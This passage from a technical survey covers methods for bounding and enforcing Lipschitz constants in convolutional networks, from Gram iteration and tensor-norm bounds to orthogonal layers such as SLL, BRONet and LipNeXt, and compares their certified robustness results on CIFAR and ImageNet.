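Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. Each multiplication squares all the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the sum. The other terms are never negative, so the result never falls below the true norm. For singular values 2 and 1, the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031, 2.001 and 2.000002. In practice, the algorithm also rescales the matrix each time to prevent overflow and undoes the scaling at the end.

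Convergence is slower when the largest singular values are equal. For the 64×64 identity matrix, whose largest singular value is 1, the bound starts at 8, which is LipBound's value for the copying layer with a 1×1 kernel. Five successive multiplications lower it to 2.83, 1.68, 1.30, 1.14 and 1.07.

Delattre and colleagues compared the method with power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2,000×1,000. A negative error is an underestimate.

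| Method | Average relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 steps | −3.3 × 10⁻² | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 steps | −1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10.3 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 steps | −2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | +6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 steps | +4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 ms |

For a convolutional layer, Gram iteration runs on the channel matrices at all frequencies in parallel, and the largest result is the layer's bound. The next table covers whole networks trained on ImageNet. Each ratio compares a method's Lipschitz bound for the network with the bound from 100 steps of power iteration per layer.

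| Method | ResNet-18 ratio | Time | ResNet-152 ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram iteration | 1.47 | 0.039 s | 1.92 | 0.26 s |
| Sedghi and colleagues | 1.47 | 185 s | 1.92 | 725 s |
| Singla and Feizi | 88 | 0.50 s | 84,000 | 2.05 s |
| LipBound | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.039 s | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 0.12 s |
| Power iteration | 1 | 0.71 s | 1 | 3.01 s |

LipBound was still fast, but its errors made the bound for the whole network useless. Its estimate was 1.4 times the reference value in the first layer of ResNet-18 and 7.7 times in the last. Gram iteration matched the exact values for circular padding, so its remaining excess over the reference must come from the difference in padding and any underestimate in the reference.

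Because of the difference in padding, the 2023 method also does not give a strict upper bound for zero-padded layers. Delattre and colleagues write that their values for ResNet-18 are always above the reference, but their table has a layer where Gram iteration gives 4.39 and the reference is 4.41.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, closed this gap in two ways. One method convolves the kernel with itself instead of using the Fourier transform. It needs no assumption about wrap-around, but a 3×3 kernel grows to 5×5, 9×9 and 17×17 in three rounds. The other method keeps the circular calculation and multiplies the result by

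$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{2^{-t}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor}{n},$$

where $k$ is now the kernel width. This is Pfister and Bresler's correction, which the repeated squaring makes much smaller. For a 3×3 kernel on a 224×224 image with $t=5$, the factor is about 1.005. The proof applies the inequality to a polynomial of degree $2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor$, though, and for that degree $\alpha$ should be twice as large. The factor is then about 1.011, still far below the 1.25 that LipBound needs with a ten-point grid.

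Delattre and colleagues also used the 2023 bound in training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times with each method, penalizing every convolutional layer whose estimated norm exceeded 1. Accuracy was 93.48% with Gram iteration, 93.32% without a penalty, and 90.66% with LipBound. One pass through the training data took 31.9 seconds with Gram iteration, 37.4 with LipBound, and 11.4 without a penalty. On ImageNet, Gram iteration raised accuracy from 69.76% to 70.77% and added about 5% to the training time.

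The loss of accuracy with LipBound results from the fixed target. If LipBound is seven times too high, training pushes the layer's true norm towards one seventh of the target. The 2021 penalty uses the logarithm of the bound and has no fixed target, so this experiment does not test the original method. The experiment also measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so it does not show whether the tighter bound makes networks more robust.

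### A bound from the kernel tensor

Gram iteration on the Fourier side handles a matrix for every frequency, so its memory use grows with the image. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, returned to bounds that depend only on the kernel. They treat the weights as a four-dimensional array $K$, indexed by output channel, input channel, row and column. Its tensor norm $\|K\|_\sigma$ is the largest modulus that the sum

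$$\sum_{p,q,i,j}K_{pqij}\,a_p\,b_q\,r_i\,s_j$$

can reach when $a,b,r,s$ are complex vectors of length 1. They proved that

$$\|K\|_\sigma\le\sigma_1(M)\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|K\|_\sigma.$$

To derive the upper bound, we consider one frequency at a time. The wave multipliers along the rows and columns of the kernel form two vectors of lengths $\sqrt h$ and $\sqrt w$. Dividing each by its length gives a permitted choice of $r$ and $s$, and maximizing over all choices can only increase the sum. The lower bound means the upper bound is too high by a factor of at most $\sqrt{hw}$, however many channels the layer has. The upper bound is also never worse than Singla and Feizi's, because the tensor norm cannot exceed the norm of any matrix made by rearranging the same weights.

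On the 3×3 layers of a trained ResNet-18 that do not skip pixels, the bound was between 1.01 and 1.43 times the true norm, compared with 1.12 to 1.56 times for Singla and Feizi's bound. When Grishina and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, an epoch took 141.0 seconds without a penalty, 143.6 with the tensor norm and 242.5 with LipBound. The tensor method adds little training time because the weights change little between steps, so one update of the previous vectors is enough. Gram iteration ran out of memory in this test, but Delattre's group had trained the same architecture on ImageNet using an explicit gradient formula that reduced memory use from 9.8 to 4.3 gigabytes.

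The gains in accuracy were small. With the usual penalty on large weights, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 73.84% without a norm penalty, 74.91% with Singla and Feizi's bound, and 74.99% with the tensor norm.

The theorem guarantees an upper bound only if the tensor norm is correct. A form of power iteration computes the norm by searching for the four vectors that give the maximum value. The search can stop at a local maximum and underestimate the norm, so Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts when no good starting point is available. The vectors must also be complex. For one small kernel in their paper, real vectors give a "bound" of 4 for a layer whose norm is 8.

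### Why a certificate needs a bound from above

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too large, whereas overestimating it only makes the radius smaller than it could be. A method designed as an upper bound can still give too low a value if it relies on power iteration. In tests by Delattre and colleagues, Singla and Feizi's method gave 2.03 for a layer with a reference norm of 2.05.

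Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed how badly a certifier can fail when it underestimates a network's Lipschitz constant. They examined software by Leino and colleagues that trains networks for certified robustness and then certifies individual predictions. They took a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but a bug caused the software to compute one that was far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to any change of size up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

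They found two other flaws in the software. It certified any output that gave all classes equal scores, at every radius, although such an output has no margin. When the weights were very small, rounding errors could make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero.

None of these three flaws comes from power iteration, which Tobler and colleagues criticize separately as a design flaw. Brau and colleagues suggest Gram iteration as a remedy. The certifier from Tobler's group computes its bounds once, after training, with a slower method that is guaranteed not to underestimate. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, and a program verifier has checked the proof against the code. So far it handles only dense ReLU networks, not convolutional ones.

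## From a training penalty to networks with a built-in limit

The 2021 paper put LipBound to work as a penalty during training. Araujo and colleagues adjusted a network's weights to minimize the average, over the training images, of

$$\underbrace{\max_{\|\tau\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(N(x+\tau),y\big)}_{\text{loss under attack}}\;+\;\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{i\le\ell}\|K_i\|_F}_{\text{size of the weights}}\;+\;\lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_{i<\ell}\log \text{LipBound}(K_i)}_{\text{amplification}}.$$

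Here $N$ is the network, $K_i$ holds the weights of the $i$-th of its $\ell$ layers, and $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The first term, used for adversarial training, is the loss under the worst change $\tau$ to the image that moves no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. Finding this change exactly is too hard, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the loss and clips the result back to the limit. The second term is weight decay, which discourages large weights. The third sums the logarithm of LipBound over the convolutional layers, leaving out the final dense layer. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

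### What the penalty presses on

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so halving any layer's bound lowers the penalty by the same amount, whether the bound was 100 or 2.

Taking the logarithm also keeps a constant factor of error out of the gradient, but the overestimate from having many channels varies with the weights. For a 1×1 kernel, LipBound is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values $\sigma_k$, and

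$$\frac{\partial \log \text{LipBound}}{\partial \sigma_j}=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

If a layer has singular values 2 and 1, the penalty pushes them down with strengths 0.4 and 0.2. A penalty on the logarithm of the true spectral norm would push down the larger one with strength 0.5 and not affect the smaller one. LipBound therefore also weakens directions that have no effect on the layer's Lipschitz constant and may carry useful information.

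In practice, the penalty also included a bound for batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel to a standard spread. Araujo and colleagues mention this in passing, but without it, a penalty on the convolution alone could fall while the network went on computing the same function. If training shrinks a convolution's weights tenfold, a normalization step right after it divides by a spread ten times smaller and restores the old output.

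They describe the product of the layers' bounds as an upper bound for the whole network, but this doesn't hold with skip connections. If each of the 24 convolutions in the 12 blocks of their CIFAR network had norm 0.7, the product would be about 0.0002, ignoring the other layers. With the skip connections, the valid bound is $(1+0.49)^{12}$, or about 120.

### Accuracy under attack

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Araujo and colleagues used a 28-layer Wide ResNet at ten times the usual width. They trained it with ten PGD steps and a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, then tested it under the same limit with 200 steps and ten restarts. They also tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that causes an error, and capped that change at 0.6 or 0.8. They chose $\lambda_2=0.008$ after searching over ten values. The table shows the percentage of test images classified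 correctly.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 per value | Carlini–Wagner, 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.4 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 33.4 |
| with power-iteration penalty | 78.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| with LipBound penalty | 80.8 | 45.7 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 59.1 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
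| with LipBound penalty | 55.2 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 22.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the LipBound penalty lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points but raised accuracy by 3.1 points against PGD and 10.4 against the larger Carlini–Wagner attack. The larger gain against Carlini–Wagner is expected, since that attack makes Euclidean changes and the spectral norm limits Euclidean distances. LipBound also did better than power iteration, but only its advantage against PGD is reasonably clear, because against Carlini–Wagner at 0.8 the difference is 1.9 points and the LipBound runs vary by 2.0.

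The ImageNet experiment used ResNet-101 and a much weaker penalty, with $\lambda_2=0.001$. Clean accuracy rose from 50.9% to 51.9%. Accuracy rose from 11.8% to 12.3% under PGD with a limit of 0.031 per value, and from 9.9% to 12.9% under Carlini–Wagner at Euclidean distance 3. Araujo and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for ImageNet, and the half-point gain under PGD could easily be chance. The Carlini–Wagner gain is more convincing because it also appears at distances 1 and 2 and grows with the strength of the penalty.

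These results were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower all of them. The paper reports no certified radius. A certificate would also have used a different distance from training, which limited the change to each pixel value, whereas the penalty controls Euclidean length. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 is a Euclidean change of 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover everything PGD was allowed to do.

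Lowering the Lipschitz constant does not by itself enlarge a certified radius. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 0.1 reduces its Lipschitz constant and its margins tenfold, so every radius stays the same. Training has to raise the margin relative to the constant. The simplest way is to fix the constant at 1 and use a loss that rewards larger margins.

### Layers that cannot stretch

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but the layer then shrinks signals in every direction except the strongest. A signal scaled by a singular value of 0.5 in each of 20 layers comes out about a million times weaker, and so does the gradient used for training. Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the signal's length.

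Two kinds of orthogonal layer start from a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, one with $A^\top=-A$. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, since $\exp(A)^\top\exp(A)=\exp(-A)\exp(A)=I$. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) approximates this exponential with a truncated series, which takes 6 to 12 convolutions per layer in both training and inference. The Cayley layer computes $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ at each frequency of the Fourier transform, so it needs a matrix inverse for each one. Another orthogonal layer, LOT, starts from an unrestricted matrix and needs an inverse square root, which it approximates by Newton's method, using a lot of time and memory.

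The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) gives up exact orthogonality for speed. It divides each column of $W$ by a number computed directly from the entries of $W^\top W$, without iteration. However, as Delattre and colleagues point out, this can scale the weights down more than necessary.

Araujo went on to co-author two layers that put the limit on a whole residual block. Atif is not an author of either. The convex potential layer (CPL), from 2022, is

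$$h(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\sigma(W^\top x+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU and $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The subtracted part is a step down the slope of a convex, bowl-shaped function, and steps of this size never push two points further apart. The cost is an estimate of $\|W\|_2$ at every training step.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replaced the spectral norm with a diagonal matrix $T$ that has a simple formula:

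$$h(x)=x-2WT^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x+b),\qquad T_{ii}=\sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

The positive numbers $q_i$ are trained along with $W$. The layer is called the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) because it is derived using semidefinite programming, a branch of optimization.

The proof that SLL is 1-Lipschitz has two steps. The first shows that $z^\top W^\top W z\le z^\top Tz$ for every vector $z$. For any positive $q_i$ and $q_j$,

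$$|z_iz_j|\le\frac12\left(z_i^2\frac{q_j}{q_i}+z_j^2\frac{q_i}{q_j}\right),$$

because the difference between the two sides is half a square. Multiplying by $|W^\top W|_{ij}$ and adding over all $i$ and $j$ gives $z^\top Tz$ on the right and at least $z^\top W^\top Wz$ on the left. Araujo, Havens and colleagues reach the same inequality through the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates a matrix's eigenvalues from the sizes of its entries.

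For the second step, take two inputs that differ by $\Delta$. Let $u=W^\top\Delta$, and let $v$ be the resulting difference after ReLU. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so each $v_i$ is $u_i$ times a number between 0 and 1, and $v_i^2\le u_iv_i$. The squared distance between the outputs is then

$$\begin{aligned}\|\Delta-2WT^{-1}v\|^2&=\|\Delta\|^2-4u^\top T^{-1}v+4(T^{-1}v)^\top W^\top W(T^{-1}v)\\&\le\|\Delta\|^2-4\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i-v_i^2}{T_{ii}}\;\le\;\|\Delta\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

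The first inequality uses step one with $z=T^{-1}v$, and the second uses the limit on ReLU's slope. The semidefinite programs in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) also use this limit, and they bound a network's Lipschitz constant more tightly than the product of its layers' norms does.

With a single input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $-|x|$. Its slope is 1 for negative $x$ and −1 for positive $x$, so it doesn't weaken the signal. If $T$ were 4 instead of 1, the output for positive $x$ would be $x/2$, and as $T$ grows the layer approaches the identity. Too large a $T$ therefore wastes some of the layer's capacity, but the Lipschitz guarantee still holds.

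The numbers $q_i$ help keep $T$ small. For the one-row matrix $W=(2\;\;1)$, equal $q_i$ give $T=\mathrm{diag}(6,3)$, which is AOL's scaling. Setting $q=(2,1)$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(5,5)$, which is CPL's scaling, since $\|W\|_2^2=5$. SLL can learn either scaling or one in between. Its main restriction is that the residual form requires the input and output to have the same size. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) notes this requirement and pads its inputs with zeros to meet it.

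The next table gives the 2023 paper's training times on CIFAR-10 and certified robust accuracy, in percent, at two Euclidean radii.

| Layer | Weights | Time per epoch | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 30 s | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27M | 52 s | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136M | 64 s | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| CPL | 236M | 163 s | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
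| SLL | 236M | 105 s | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |

According to an October 2023 erratum, a fault in the code made the conference paper's SLL results inaccurate. The revised paper's main table has 65.8% and 51.3% at these radii, while two later papers use the lower figures shown here. SLL trains faster than CPL at the same size and, even by the lower figures, certifies far more images at the larger radius. The choice of loss explains part of that gap, since AOL and SLL are trained for a wide margin, which lowers their clean accuracy.

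### Penalties against built-in limits

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, ran a fairer comparison. They changed only the convolutional layers of one architecture, LiResNet, and kept the same loss and additional training images. The original LiResNet layers have no built-in limit. Training estimates their norms by power iteration and includes the resulting bound in the loss, which favors a margin that is large relative to the network's Lipschitz constant.

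This penalty-based version certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255, compared with 78.2% for SOC, 77.7% for Cayley, 76.8% for SLL and 76.4% for LOT. Cayley and LOT had fewer layers because larger versions did not fit in memory. A penalty can thus match a built-in limit when the loss also rewards margin, which the 2021 loss did not do. The penalty-based version's certificates still depend on running power iteration long enough to avoid an underestimate.

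Lai and colleagues' own layer scored 78.3%, the best of the group by a hair. It has the form

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ has fewer columns than rows. The matrix $P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects onto the directions spanned by $V$, so $P^2=P$ and $W^2=I-4P+4P=I$. Since $W$ is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. Geometrically, it reverses the directions in $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The only inverse is of a small matrix, and there is no series to truncate. For convolutions the layer applies this formula separately at each frequency, as the circulant methods do. One such layer can only reflect, so it cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but a deep stack of them performed well.

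Their network, BRONet, combines this layer with a loss that subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score, which forces the network to score that class higher than the others by a margin. The loss also shrinks for images that already have a wide margin, which leaves capacity for the others. On ImageNet, the loss raised accuracy more than the layer did. Adding the loss to LiResNet raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A change in how the network reduces image size added half a percentage point, and the reflection layer added another half.

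### Shifts instead of kernels

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) dropped learned convolution kernels in *LipNeXt*. They proved that a convolution on one channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, flipping its sign if the weight is −1. For kernels much smaller than the image, the generating function $f$ explains why. Preserving all distances requires $|f(\omega)|^2=1$ at every frequency, so every non-constant term in $|f|^2$ must be zero. In one dimension, if the kernel had more than one non-zero weight, the coefficient of the highest-frequency term would be the product of the first and last of them, which is not zero.

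A LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each direction, and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the channels. Every step is 1-Lipschitz. The optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying them at each update by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix. This matrix is small, so a few terms of the exponential's series are enough to approximate it, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

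Avoiding Fourier transforms made much larger networks affordable. On the same hardware, an epoch of ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion weights and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. These are the results in percent, with "extra" marking models that also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model:

| Model | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
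|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, extra | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, extra | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet, BRONet, extra | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |

A separate LipNeXt model, trained for larger radii, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, compared with the previous best of 14.2% in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points without synthetic images, but by only half a point when BRONet uses them, and LipNeXt has 23 times as many weights.

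The radii are also small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale. On a 224×224 ImageNet image, it moves each value by less than a tenth of a step.

LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues note that its guarantee therefore depends on the precision of the arithmetic throughout. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents counterexamples in which rounding alone invalidates certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumed exact arithmetic. The paper proposes a method that accounts for rounding, but the implementation covers only dense ReLU networks.

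### Proven accuracy and accuracy under attack

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%, from adversarial training by Bartoldson and colleagues on 300 million synthetic images. That figure is for changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, while LipNeXt's 81.7% is for changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255, or 0.14, so the two can't be compared directly. The per-value limit allows changes up to 1.74 long, twelve times the certified radius. But the certificate also covers a change of 36/255 in a single value, which exceeds the per-value limit.

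In the 2021 results, the LipBound-regularized network kept 54.7% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at a Euclidean distance of 0.6. The 512-million-weight LipNeXt has a proven accuracy of 55.8% at a Euclidean distance of 0.42. The proof covers a shorter distance, but it holds against any attack within that distance, including future ones.

More data helps both approaches, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's group predicted a ceiling near 90% for accuracy under attack. Reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ operations, compared with the roughly $10^{21}$ they used.

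### Attention has no Lipschitz constant

None of these methods works for ordinary attention, the central layer of transformers. Attention takes a list of tokens, such as patches of an image, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between tokens, so a change in one token is multiplied by the size of the others.

The problem appears with just three tokens, the numbers $0$, $t$ and $-t$, when all the learned weights are 1. The first output gives the three tokens equal weight, so it is 0. A small change in the first token shifts weight towards $t$ or $-t$, and the output moves by $(2t^2+1)/3$ times that change. This factor is 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$, and no constant bounds it for every $t$. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for real images, but it can be far too large to certify anything.

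Some researchers replace the products with squared distances between tokens, which gives a Lipschitz constant that grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, and it also replaces the usual normalization layers because they amplify without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they think these substitutes are mainly useful for stabilizing training.
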